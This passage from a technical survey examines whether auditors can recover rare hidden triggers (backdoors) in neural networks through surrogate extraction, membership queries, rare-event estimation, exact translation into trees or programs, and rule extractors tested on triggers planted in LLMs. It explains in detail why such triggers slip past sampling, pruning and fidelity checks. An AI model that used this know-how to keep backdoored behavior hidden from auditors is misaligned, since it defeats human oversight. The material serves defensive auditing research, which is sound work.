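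The tree first tested whether an earlier payment had exceeded 373,000, which was true of only 6 of the 30,000 real clients. Nearly all the others (29,928) ended up in a single leaf that predicted default. Someone without the real data would have seen only the 82.7% and had no reason to doubt the tree. Marton and colleagues also found that using more than 10,000 queries did not improve fidelity in their experiments, because the additional queries came from the same wrong parts of the input space.

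Their own method, the Interpretation Net, avoids queries. It is a second network that takes the first network's weights as input and outputs a tree. It was trained on many networks that were themselves trained on synthetic data. For the credit network, its tree reached 75.8% fidelity on real clients. The misleading tree predicted default for all but seven clients and matched the network 25.3% of the time, so the network must predict "no default" for roughly 75% of them. A surrogate that always answered "no default" would therefore have done almost as well as the Interpretation Net's tree.

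Like Craven, Marton and colleagues want a surrogate to match the network mainly where real data are dense, but an auditor looking for a trigger also has to consider inputs where real data are sparse. It seems best to use two sets of queries, one resembling real cases and one much wider, and to report fidelity on each separately.

### Chosen queries

An extraction method can choose its queries instead of drawing them at random. In learning theory, a *membership query* lets the learner pick any input and receive the function's output, and query-based extraction needs nothing else from a network. Choosing well can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. In the previous section, 30 chosen queries were enough to find the whole pattern, starting from a single triggered application.

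Choosing the queries helps much less in finding that first application. An auditor can set x1 = no in every query so that ordinary approvals never mask the trigger. This reduces the number of random queries needed for 95% confidence from 4.2 million to 3.1 million. If the auditor also knew which 20 inputs the pattern uses, 1,048,576 queries would cover every combination of them, about a quarter of the original 4.2 million. But an auditor would rarely know which inputs those are.

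The best-known positive result is an algorithm that Kushilevitz and Mansour published in 1993. It uses membership queries to learn any reasonably small decision tree, with a small error under the uniform distribution. It runs in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem. The algorithm looks for groups of inputs whose parity (whether an odd or even number of them are "yes") correlates with the function's answer. It keeps the groups whose correlation exceeds a threshold and combines their parities in a weighted vote.

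For the loan network, the rule "approve if x1 and x2" produces four correlations of size 0.5, which are easy to find. The trigger's effect is spread over about four million parities, each with a correlation of at most 1.5 in a million. A threshold low enough to keep these correlations would require more queries than there are possible applications. With any practical threshold, the algorithm returns the ordinary rule without the trigger. This result still meets the algorithm's accuracy requirement, because its error is far below any usual ε.

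Other algorithms aim to learn the exact function. The algorithm in *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, 2019) needs roughly 2^(2d) + 2^d·log n queries for a tree on n inputs that is at most d tests deep. This works very well for shallow trees, even with thousands of inputs. But a tree that computes the loan network exactly has to be 22 tests deep, because on some applications it must check x1, x2 and all 20 conditions. The first term is then 2^44, about 16,000 times the number of possible applications, so trying them all would take fewer queries.

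No algorithm can avoid this problem in the worst case. Suppose a function returns 1 on a single n-bit input and 0 on the other 2^n − 1. Each query that returns 0 rules out only the input queried. A learner may therefore need about 2^n queries in the worst case and about half that many on average.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use these functions as an example in their theory of backdoors. The class has a VC dimension of 1, which makes it about as simple as a class can be by learning theory's standard measure of complexity. It is also trivial to learn approximately, because "always 0" is wrong on only one input. Yet these functions can be among the hardest to learn exactly, which is what recovering a hidden trigger requires.

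Rarity is only one obstacle to finding a trigger with queries. Christiano and colleagues also describe a 2022 result by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, who used digital signatures to build a backdoor that a suitable small change to any input can activate. Many inputs therefore trigger the backdoor, but someone who can only query the model has no feasible way to find even one input on which it differs from the clean original.

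Learning theory has a second kind of query, the *equivalence query*, that would solve the problem. The learner submits a complete candidate function and receives either "yes", if the candidate is equivalent to the target, or a counterexample (Tamon, 2014, *Learning with the Aid of an Oracle*). Bshouty proved in *Exact Learning via the Monotone Theory* (1993) that membership and equivalence queries together are enough to learn any function with yes/no inputs and a yes/no answer as a decision tree. An auditor who submitted "approve if x1 and x2" would get back a triggered application and could work out the rest in 30 membership queries.

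There is no direct way to run an equivalence query on a network, because answering it means finding any input on which the network and the extract disagree, and that is the hard part. Extraction methods usually test a random sample instead, as the method for state machines does with its 600 sequences, so the 3/p rule applies again.

Even with enough queries, finding a suitable tree can take too much computation. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, proved that PAC learning decision trees is NP-hard, even with membership queries, if the result must also be a decision tree. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do this efficiently for every distribution. Kushilevitz and Mansour avoid this difficulty by fixing the distribution and returning a vote over parities, which a person would struggle to read. An almost polynomial-time algorithm that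 returns a tree has existed since 2022, but it works only for the uniform distribution.

### Estimating a rare event without waiting for it

An auditor may be able to learn that a model has rare behavior without finding the trigger. Wu and Hilton study how to estimate the probability that a model produces a particular output when that probability is too small to measure by sampling. If the probability is far below 1/n, n samples almost always give an estimate of zero, whether the true value is 10^-10 or 10^-20.

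Wu and Hilton tested small language models with one, two or four layers that always output the highest-scoring *token* (a word or piece of a word). The inputs were random strings from eight distributions, and the target tokens had probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times. Wu and Hilton ran the model about 4.3 billion times per distribution to get the true probabilities.

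One family of methods uses *importance sampling*. It draws inputs from a different distribution q in which the event is more common, and corrects for this by weighting each input by p(x)/q(x), its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under q. For the loan network, q might give each of the 20 pattern answers a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5. About 9% of the queries would then show the disagreement, each with a weight of about 8 in a million. Multiplying the two gives the correct rate of 7 in 10 million, and a thousand queries would typically estimate it to within about 10%.

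Choosing q is hard without knowing the pattern. Wu and Hilton use gradients, which measure how much the target token's score would change if an input token changed. This works when each part of the pattern raises the score a little by itself. If the parts have no effect until all of them are present, the gradients don't show which tokens to change, and the estimate stays at zero until the search finds a triggering input by chance.

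The other family, *activation extrapolation*, does not need such an input. The main version records the model's internal activations just before the output, splits each into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs as though they were independent, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Wu and Hilton found importance sampling more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both more accurate than plain sampling. They still consider activation extrapolation promising because it can be easy to estimate the probability of an output even when finding an input that produces it is infeasible. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen value of SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, but treating its output as random immediately gives the probability of that value.

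Their ranking depended on a correction that adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026) ran the same benchmark without the correction in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The importance-sampling estimates for the rarest tokens often collapsed to zero, while the recombination estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. It keeps the activations closest to producing the target, varies them, and repeats, then multiplies the fractions kept in each round to estimate the probability. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on two of the three models and tied with recombination on the third.

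In an audit, a false zero is worse than an overestimate because it ends the investigation, whereas an overestimate only adds some work. Recombination did better when Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates more heavily, so its bias may be preferable here. Their own method sometimes produced severe underestimates, which they traced to fitting a distribution that matched the real activations poorly. A trigger could cause the same problem if it produces activations unlike any in the ordinary sample.

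These methods also need a definition of the event. Defining it as "the network approves" would not help with the loan network, which approves a quarter of uniformly sampled applications. "The network and the surrogate disagree" would work in principle, since a computer can check it for any input, but none of these experiments tried it.

Two other studies address a different source of rarity. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a harmful reply once in a million attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's activations to make such replies more common and then reweights the results, which takes fewer samples than sampling the unaltered model until they appear. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) alters the model's weights instead. For events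 with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used for training. Both methods hold the prompt fixed, so if the prompt does not contain the trigger, even a perfect estimate leaves out how the model would behave when the trigger is present.

One can also estimate the probability of a rare event without running the network on any inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from a formula for the input distribution and uses the weights to calculate how its averages, correlations and higher-order statistics change from layer to layer. The paper tests this on feedforward networks with random weights. Using as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples, the method estimated probabilities of around 2 in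 a million with an error of less than 30%. Plain sampling with the same amount of computation would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

A rate of 2 in a million is close to that of the loan trigger, but the accuracy depends on the weights being random, and a backdoor's weights are not. Wu and colleagues list trained networks and networks with adversarially chosen weights as open problems. They expect solving either to require access to the training history or to the adversary's process for choosing the weights, and an auditor who receives a finished network from a stranger has neither.

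## Can a network be translated exactly into a tree, rules or code?

For many networks, a computer can use algebra alone to rewrite the weights as a tree or program that gives the same answer as the network on every input. Such a translation contains every trigger, however rare, without anyone having to find it first with queries. Exactness alone is easy to achieve, since a table with one line for each possible application would also match the loan network perfectly. It is harder to keep the translation short without losing some of the network's behavior.

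### Why a ReLU network is a tree

Most exact translations depend on one activation function, the *rectified linear unit* or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A hidden node with this function, or *unit*, is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs its weighted sum. Once we know which units are on, the whole network reduces to one linear formula in the original inputs, because the units that are off contribute nothing and a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. When a different set of units is on, the formula is different, so the network's function is *piecewise linear*.

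Two units are enough to build the loan network. Let m be the number of the pattern's 20 inputs that have the value the pattern requires. This count is itself linear: an input that should be "yes" contributes x, and an input that should be "no" contributes 1 − x. With 1 for yes and 0 for no:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)      on only if x1 and x2 are both yes
h2 = ReLU(m - 19)           on only if all 20 inputs match
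score = h1 + h2 - 0.5       approve if the score is above 0
```

To turn this into a tree, test the units one after another and write the remaining formula at the end of each path:

```
x1 + x2 > 1?
  no:   m > 19?
          no:   score = -0.5                   refuse
          yes:  score = m - 19.5               approve
  yes:  m > 19?
          no:   score = x1 + x2 - 1.5          approve
          yes:  score = x1 + x2 + m - 20.5     approve
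```

This tree agrees with the network on every application, including the 768 that "approve if x1 and x2" gets wrong. Its tests combine several inputs, which makes it an *oblique* or *multivariate* tree. On a yes/no form, each leaf has a single answer. With numerical inputs, the score can be positive in one part of a leaf and negative in another, so a classification tree needs a final test on the score itself.

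In a deeper network, the later tests differ from branch to branch. Suppose a second layer contains the unit h3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1). Where h1 and h2 are both off, the sum inside h3 is −1, so h3 is always off and needs no test. Where only h1 is on, the test for h3 is x1 + x2 > 2, which no application can pass. Where both are on, the test is x1 + x2 + m > 21, which every application in that branch passes. Three units allow eight on/off patterns, but only four can occur here.

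*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has a tree of this kind that gives the same output on every input. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) gives an algorithm for converting networks that control machines. In its geometric description, each unit cuts the space of inputs in two, later layers cut the pieces again, and every final piece is a convex polyhedron, a region with flat sides and no dents. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) uses a similar algorithm to produce programs from trained networks, using only their weights and biases.

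*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) extends exact translation from basic networks to convolutional networks, which process images, and recurrent networks, which process sequences. Its method, RENTT, accepts any activation function made of straight segments. A curved activation function must first be approximated with straight segments, so the tree is no longer exact, and each extra segment makes the tree larger.

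### How fast the tree grows

Each of the N units is on or off, so there are at most 2^N patterns, and the tree has at most 2^N leaves before any final test on the score.

| Hidden units | Largest possible number of leaves |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 512 |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

Many networks stay well below this limit. For example, in a network with two inputs, 100 units in a single layer correspond to 100 straight lines on a plane, which divide it into at most 5,051 pieces. But Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, designed networks that reach the limit, with M units representing a tree with 2^M leaves. These networks stay compact because all branches share the same units, which a tree written out in full has to repeat in every branch.

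*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* describes the challenge as finding and storing all the pieces. Monke and colleagues designed RENTT to save time and memory, but they warn that it may not scale to more complex networks and data such as images.

Even a small tree can be hard to read if each test combines hundreds of inputs. Monke and colleagues therefore use the tree to calculate *feature importance*, numbers that express how much each input contributes to the output, for a single decision, a region of inputs or an entire dataset. In their experiments, common methods such as LIME and SHAP gave different numbers, and only RENTT's matched the expected answer where one was known. They concede that "importance" has several meanings, so such comparisons can favor whichever meaning the researchers prefer. Rare behavior hardly changes the figures for an entire dataset, just as it hardly changes average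 fidelity.

Explaining a single decision doesn't require the whole tree. Running the network on one application shows which units are on, and this pattern identifies both the path and the formula at its end. An auditor who already had an application containing the trigger could therefore see exactly how the network scored it, with almost no computation. The computation is exponential only when someone wants to see every leaf, including those that no known input reaches.

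### NN2Rules

A test on a weighted sum of 30 inputs does not look like a rule a person would write. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) presents an exact method whose rules test one input at a time, as in "color is red and size is big". Earlier weight-based methods treated a hidden node as a switch with an output near 0 or 1. That suits the sigmoid, an older S-shaped activation function, but not ReLU, whose output can be any positive number. Some earlier methods also limited rule length. One from 2000 runs in a reasonable time only if the number of conditions per rule is capped, and a cap below 20 would exclude the loan trigger.

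NN2Rules makes a list for each unit, in which every rule has a linear formula attached. Lal and Mithal illustrate this with a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its color (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). One of its hidden units simplifies to

ReLU(3·red + medium + big − 3),

where each word stands for 1 if it applies and 0 if it does not. For a red tomato, this equals medium + big. For a yellow one, the sum is always negative and the unit is off. The unit's list is therefore "if red: medium + big; otherwise: 0". NN2Rules combines these lists layer by layer and discards combinations that contradict each other. For the whole tomato network, it finds that a tomato counts as ripe if it is red and medium or red and big.

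The method requires a network that chooses between two classes, and every input must be a category with a fixed set of values, so users first have to sort numbers such as age into ranges. Lal and Mithal claim that the full rule list then gives the same answer as the network on any input. This claim relies on a search that finds every valid combination of values and no invalid ones. It applies directly to ReLU units, but sigmoid units have to be approximated with steps.

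Lal and Mithal tested NN2Rules on four public datasets, using networks with only nine hidden units (six in one layer and three in the next). A tree with linear tests would need at most 512 leaves to represent such a network, or 1,024 with a final test on the score. For the network that predicts whether a person has a high income, NN2Rules produced 12,802 rules for the "yes" answers alone.

Part of this increase comes from testing one input at a time. Another part arises because NN2Rules takes the inputs in a fixed order, which lets it combine lists quickly. A rule that tests the fifth input must then also specify the first four, which breaks broad rules into many narrow ones. On the loan form, if the pattern's 20 inputs come last in the order, the trigger's single rule becomes 768 rules with 30 conditions each, and each rule covers one application.

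The datasets also have few enough possible inputs to make an exact translation easy. The income data allow 108,864 inputs and the car data 1,728, so anyone could query the network on all of them.

Because the full lists are long, Lal and Mithal also tested shorter ones that keep only the rules that cover at least one training example. They compared these with trees from a simplified TREPAN, which learns from the network's answers on the training data and makes no extra queries. They measured fidelity on all test cases and separately on those the network got wrong, because people often use explanations to find out why a model fails. The full lists have 100% fidelity on both.

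| Dataset | Rules in full list | Rules in shorter list | Shorter list, all cases | Shorter list, network's errors | TREPAN, all cases | TREPAN, network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 94.9% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% | 93.6% | 90.4% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% | 95.1% | 38.5% |

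In all eight comparisons, fidelity is lower on the network's errors than overall. Lal and Mithal explain that these errors often come from patterns that the network learned wrongly or that have too few examples in the data. A method that learns from the same data is unlikely to reproduce them.

The shorter list for the nursery data leaves out 38 rules that covered no training examples. Without them, fidelity dropped by only 1.5 percentage points overall, but by almost 47 points on the network's errors. With two classes, disagreeing with a wrong answer means giving the right one, so the shorter list corrected nearly half of the network's mistakes, and someone who relied on it to find those mistakes would have missed them. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because the samples are small (the percentages match fractions of 32 errors for the nursery data and 13 for the cars).

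Lal and Mithal nevertheless conclude that the lists "can be safely pruned in the interest of achieving better comprehensibility". That conclusion is reasonable for summarizing typical decisions, but for debugging, their own figures contradict it on two of the four datasets. A trigger that is absent from the training data would disappear from the list as those 38 rules did.

### Translating a transformer into a program

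The tree construction does not work for transformers. Their attention computes weighted averages whose weights depend on the input, so the result is not piecewise linear. Huang and colleagues translate transformers into programs instead.

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each position, called the *residual stream*. In each layer, *attention heads* first add information from the current and earlier positions to this list. A small feedforward network, the *MLP*, then processes each position separately and adds its output. After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream into *logits*, the scores for every possible next token.

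RASP, a programming language from 2021, has operations that correspond to these parts. Huang and colleagues define a dialect called D-RASP, short for Decompiled RASP. A D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which record the token at each position and the position's number. It has four main operations:

- `select` gives a score to every pair of positions. For position i and an earlier or equal position s, the score is α(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s), where q and k are variables and A is a matrix.
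- `aggregate` turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, using exp(α(i, s)) divided by the sum of these values over all s up to i. It then takes the weighted average of a variable.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function to each position separately, as an MLP does.
- `project` converts a variable into scores for the next token.

A program that finds the most frequent character in a string needs only three lines:

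```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)         # share of each character so far
logits1    = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))   # the share becomes the score
prediction = softmax(logits1)                 # scores become probabilities
```

The first line uses no selector, so all positions have equal weight and `a1` contains the share of each character. The character with the largest share gets the highest score.

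Huang and colleagues translate a trained transformer into a program by storing in separate variables the parts that the transformer adds together. The residual stream starts as the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. When an attention head in the first layer compares two positions, its score is therefore the sum of four scores: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. For each head, the program has one `select` line per score and two `aggregate` lines, one to collect information about tokens and one for positions. The next layer repeats this with all the variables that exist by then. In the finished program, every route that information can take through the attention heads has its own variable, and all the matrices come directly from the transformer's weights.

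Huang and colleagues prove that this program computes the same function as the transformer, but the proof needs an assumption about *layer normalization*. This is a step that rescales the residual stream x at each position:

(x − x̄) / √(σ²(x) + ε) · γ + β

Here x̄ is the average of the numbers in x, σ² is their variance, ε is a tiny constant, and γ and β are learned. Dividing by the spread of x makes the step nonlinear, which prevents the separation into routes. The theorem assumes that a fixed factor γ′ can replace the division, so the step becomes (x − x̄)γ′ + β.

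In a normally trained transformer, the two expressions are not exactly equal. Huang and colleagues train the factors γ′ to keep the altered model's predictions close to the original's. They also cite earlier evidence that further training can make language models satisfy the assumption with little loss of performance, although this produces a different model. The program translates the altered transformer exactly but only approximates the original. An input that causes unusually large internal values could expose the difference, because the original scales these values down and a fixed factor does not.

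The program also grows very quickly with the number of layers. Each of four heads creates a new variable from every existing one, which multiplies the number of variables by about five per layer. Since `select` compares all pairs, the number of lines grows by a factor of about 25. Huang and colleagues also split each MLP into separate functions of single variables, which makes the parts easier to interpret but increases the growth to a factor of about 100. Their formula gives these lengths for transformers with four heads per layer:

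| Layers | Lines with whole MLPs | Lines with split MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 56 |
| 2 | 612 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 13,606 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 331,700 | 16,201,616 |

The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. By the same formula, its program would have about 1.7 × 10^26 lines, even if each MLP were kept whole.

### From sixteen million lines to three

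Huang and colleagues prune the translation to get a readable program. They attach an adjustable gate to each connection between parts of the program and train the gates to minimize the sum of two terms. The first is the average difference between the pruned program's predictions and the transformer's over sampled inputs, and the second is a penalty that grows with the number of remaining connections. When a gate closes, a constant or, in some selectors, a simpler comparison replaces the missing input. The procedure first prunes whole groups of lines and writes out the details only for the groups that survive, so it never handles all 16 million lines at once.

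The next step replaces the remaining learned functions and matrices, where possible, with simple primitives from a library, such as "the two tokens are equal" or "one position earlier". It keeps a replacement only if the program still matches the transformer. Huang and colleagues repeat the pruning with different penalties and choose the shortest program that reaches 90% match accuracy on random inputs.

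Two transformers were trained to find the most frequent character, one with one layer and the other with four, both with four heads per layer. The translation of the first had 56 lines and that of the second had 16,201,616, but both shrank to a program of three lines. This suggests that the two networks had learned the same simple method.

Another of their programs copies a sequence in which no token occurs twice. It first records the preceding token at each position. It then finds the position whose recorded token matches the current one and outputs the token at that position. Researchers call this mechanism an *induction head* and have also found it in real language models.

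Huang and colleagues trained their models on sequences of up to 50 items and tested them on sequences of up to 150. For each task, they kept the model that performed best on the longer sequences.

| | Tasks | Coped with longer sequences | Successfully decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 |

The eight algorithmic tasks were finding the most frequent character, finding the more common of two bits, doing the same for three interleaved sequences, sorting, counting, copying strings without repeated tokens, copying strings without repeated pairs, and copying in reverse order. The three failures were copying with repeated tokens, adding binary numbers, and parity (deciding whether the number of ones is even). A formal language is a set of strings that follow a fixed rule, such as correctly nested brackets. Five models that handled their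 language well needed true layer normalization. The method succeeded for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 levels deep but failed for 3, so the outcome depends on the individual model as well as the task.

Whether a model can be decompiled also depends on chance in training. Huang and colleagues trained ten more models for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, varying only the random starting point, and could decompile 56 of the 80. They decompiled all ten sorting models but only one counting model.

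They attribute the failures to the models, not the method. A model that cannot handle longer sequences probably does not contain a short general program, they argue, so there is none to extract. An auditor might agree, since no program is better than a misleading one. But whether the method fails can depend on the test inputs. Huang and colleagues took six models that were almost perfect on sequences of up to 50 items and mostly useless on the longest ones. They could not decompile any of the six on the full range of lengths, but three passed when they pruned and tested on short sequences only. The resulting programs match the models on short sequences but do not describe what the models do with longer ones.

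A trigger can disappear during pruning in the same way. Suppose the transformer for the most frequent character had a backdoor that made it output "z" whenever a certain string of ten letters occurred. The string could start at 141 places in a random sequence of 150 letters from a 26-letter alphabet, so the probability that it occurs is about 141/26^10, or one in a trillion. The 16-million-line program would contain the lines that produce this behavior, but they would make no difference on any sampled sequence, so closing their gates would reduce the penalty without lowering accuracy. The method would return the same three lines as before, again with a perfect measured match. By the 3/p rule, a test would need about three trillion random sequences for a 95% chance of including the string.

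The 90% threshold would accept a program that misses a trigger present in one sequence out of 20. A 99.9% threshold would reject that program but would still accept one that misses the ten-letter string. Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether transformers learn short algorithms at all, and agreement on typical inputs is a sensible test of that.

### A transformer built for extraction

Researchers have also tried to design networks that are easy to turn into code. In 2023, Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained restricted transformers, called Transformer Programs, that convert directly into code. Tracr, a tool from the same year, does the reverse, compiling RASP programs into transformer weights. Several groups have tried to recover the programs from such weights. MIPS, a 2024 method for recurrent networks, approximates a network's internal states with integers and searches for formulas that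 describe how they change.

The Discrete Transformer of Zhang and colleagues continues this work. It stores separate numbers in place of a shared residual stream, and each module adds a new number without changing the old ones. At first, the modules read mixtures of many numbers. A temperature setting falls from 10 to 0.1 during training, which gradually restricts each module to particular numbers. By the end, an attention head can only copy one number from one position, and each small MLP normally reads just two numbers.

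Extraction then treats the two kinds of modules differently. For each attention head, Zhang and colleagues check whether it copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each MLP, they use *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits recorded inputs and outputs. A network that adds the last two numbers in a sequence yielded this result, with rounded coefficients:

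```
V0 = the current number
V1 = the previous number
V2 = the previous number
output = 1.00 * V0 + 1.00 * V1 + 0.01 * V2
```

A further simplification turns it into "current number plus previous number". For a network that checks whether two neighboring bits x and y differ, the simplified formula was x + y − 2xy, which is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise.

The extracted programs were right in every test case on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers, and in 98% and 99% of cases on two more. The programs for division by 3 and for a physics task about magnetism were right in only 67% and 2% of cases. Unlike MIPS, the method also handled tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object. All the experiments were small, and the main ones used networks of one or two layers and sequences that usually had ten items.

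The translation in *Weights to Code* is not exact. An attention head counts as copying from one position back if it does so in a large enough share of the recorded cases, and each MLP's formula has to fit only the values that occurred. If a module behaves differently on a rare input, the code will not show it. Zhang and colleagues also delete variables with small weights in the output. This shortened one program from 33 lines to 22 without making it less accurate, but a variable with a small weight can still have a large effect. With a weight of 0.01, a variable that jumps to 10,000 on a triggered input would add 100 to the output.

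The design may help auditors, though nobody seems to have tested this. An auditor could check an MLP with only two inputs over a fine grid of their values, including values that never occurred in the data, which would be impossible for a normal MLP with hundreds of inputs. However, this only helps people who train a Discrete Transformer themselves, since the method cannot convert an existing network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they give up some of what a transformer can compute to make the model interpretable.

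### The distance to large language models

Huang and colleagues decompiled transformers with at most four layers, each of which had learned a single task. They think it unlikely that a short RASP program could express a whole language model, because the training data are too varied, ranging from grammar to facts about the world. They find it plausible that language models contain short sub-programs for particular tasks, with induction heads as the main evidence, but leave this for future work. Their method would also need changes, since it assumes GPT-2's way of encoding positions, which most newer models no longer use.

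Sub-programs would help less with hidden triggers than with ordinary abilities, because researchers have to choose a task and collect inputs for it before they can extract a sub-program.

Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Smith et al. (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more direct work on specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's main long-term goal had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

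One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more. Lindsey therefore wants better monitors that inspect a model's internal activations. They can use the weights and activations without a complete translation of the network, but they examine the model only on the inputs it receives.

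## Do rule extractors recover triggers that experimenters planted?

The arithmetic for the loan network suggests that an extracted tree or rule list will usually lose a rare trigger. Experimenters can check this by planting triggers themselves. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) reports such a test on five language models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

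### Turning prompts into scores

Tree and rule learners usually need columns of numbers, but language models take text. Sovrano therefore used only prompts of the form "Explain [topic]", with between 4,179 and 10,544 topics per model, drawn from climate action, health and gender equality. The model under test rated every topic from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common, controversial or technical it is, how many disciplines it spans, and how positively people write about it. These 11 scores replaced the prompt as the extractor's input, so the extractor cannot distinguish two topics with the same scores.

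The answers were also converted into numbers. Four of these are direct measurements: length, an index of reading difficulty, and the sentiment and subjectivity scores that two small classifiers assign. Three more are a language model's ratings of the answer for slanted framing, information overload and oversimplification.

Sovrano planted three sets of instructions of increasing complexity:

```
univariate:    if common <= 4: answer in one sentence
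               else: answer in several paragraphs

conjunctive:   if common <= 2 and positive >= 3: answer in several paragraphs
               if positive is also >= 4: be subjective and negative

non-convex:    the conjunctive instructions, plus
               if interdisciplinary is 1, 3 or 5: use convoluted language
```

"Non-convex" refers to the gaps between 1, 3 and 5. A single rule made of cutoffs can describe only an unbroken range, so stating this condition takes several rules.

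Each of the 14 trigger-behavior pairs matches a condition with one output measure it affects. Three are univariate, five conjunctive and six non-convex. A program implemented the triggers without changing the models' weights. It looked up each topic's scores and, if they met the condition, added the instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message.

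### Exact matches and functional agreement

*Mean reciprocal rank* (MRR) measures how high the correct rule appears in the extractor's ranked list. If the first exact match for a trigger is at position r, the trigger scores 1/r, or 0 if there is no match among the first k rules. MRR@k is the average score over all triggers. With three triggers, one matched at position 1, one at position 4 and one not at all, MRR@10 is (1 + 1/4 + 0)/3, or about 0.42. MRR@1 is the share of triggers whose exact rule comes first. An exact match must concern the same output measure as the trigger, use the same input scores and have equivalent cutoffs.

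The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) ignores how a rule is worded and compares the topics it picks out with the topics that really carry the trigger:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP counts the triggered topics that the rule picks out, and FN counts those it misses. FP counts the other topics that it picks out, and TN counts those it leaves alone. An MCC of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance agreement. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 topics carry a trigger, and a rule picks out 90 of them along with 30 others. It classifies 96% of the topics correctly, and its MCC is 0.80. A rule that picks out no topics would classify 90% correctly, but its MCC is 0 by convention.

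### How RuleSHAP changes RuleFit

Sovrano compared ordinary decision trees, RuleFit (which selects rules from boosted trees with lasso regression) and a new variant called RuleSHAP. RuleSHAP first computes SHAP values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs by averaging each input's effect over many combinations of the others. It then weights each input by the average size of its SHAP values plus their standard deviation, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

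These weights change RuleFit in two places. While the trees grow, RuleSHAP considers about one input per level and chooses it with a probability proportional to its weight. In the lasso step, it divides the penalty on each rule by the average weight ρⱼ of the inputs in that rule:

penalty = α · Σ |wⱼ| / (ρⱼ + ε)

Here wⱼ is the rule's coefficient, α sets the overall strictness, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Rules about influential inputs are therefore more likely to be kept.

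RuleSHAP also leaves support out of the final ranking, ordering rules only by the size of their coefficients. Sovrano's reason is that some planted triggers may affect only a few inputs, and RuleFit's formula would rank their rules lower. The change removes the 512-fold handicap for the loan trigger at its natural rate.

But both uses of SHAP weights can work against a rare trigger. Suppose an input contributes 1 to the output on five of 10,000 cases and nothing on the rest. Before rescaling, its weight is the average contribution, 0.0005, plus the standard deviation, 0.022, or about 0.023. An input that contributes 1 on half of the cases has a weight of 1, about 44 times as large. The tree learner is therefore 44 times less likely to try the rare input, and the lasso penalizes a rule about it 44 times as heavily. With averages alone the ratio would be 1,000, so adding the standard deviation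 greatly reduces the disadvantage. The disadvantage disappears if the trigger uses inputs that also matter for ordinary behavior, as "common" and "positive" may well do.

### What the extractors found

With 14 pairs and five models, each method had 70 chances to rank the exact rule first. Converted to counts, the results are:

| Type of trigger | Chances | Decision tree | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
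| Univariate | 15 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Conjunctive | 25 | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| Non-convex | 30 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| All | 70 | 0 | 22 | 40 |
| MRR@1 | | 0 | 0.314 | 0.571 |

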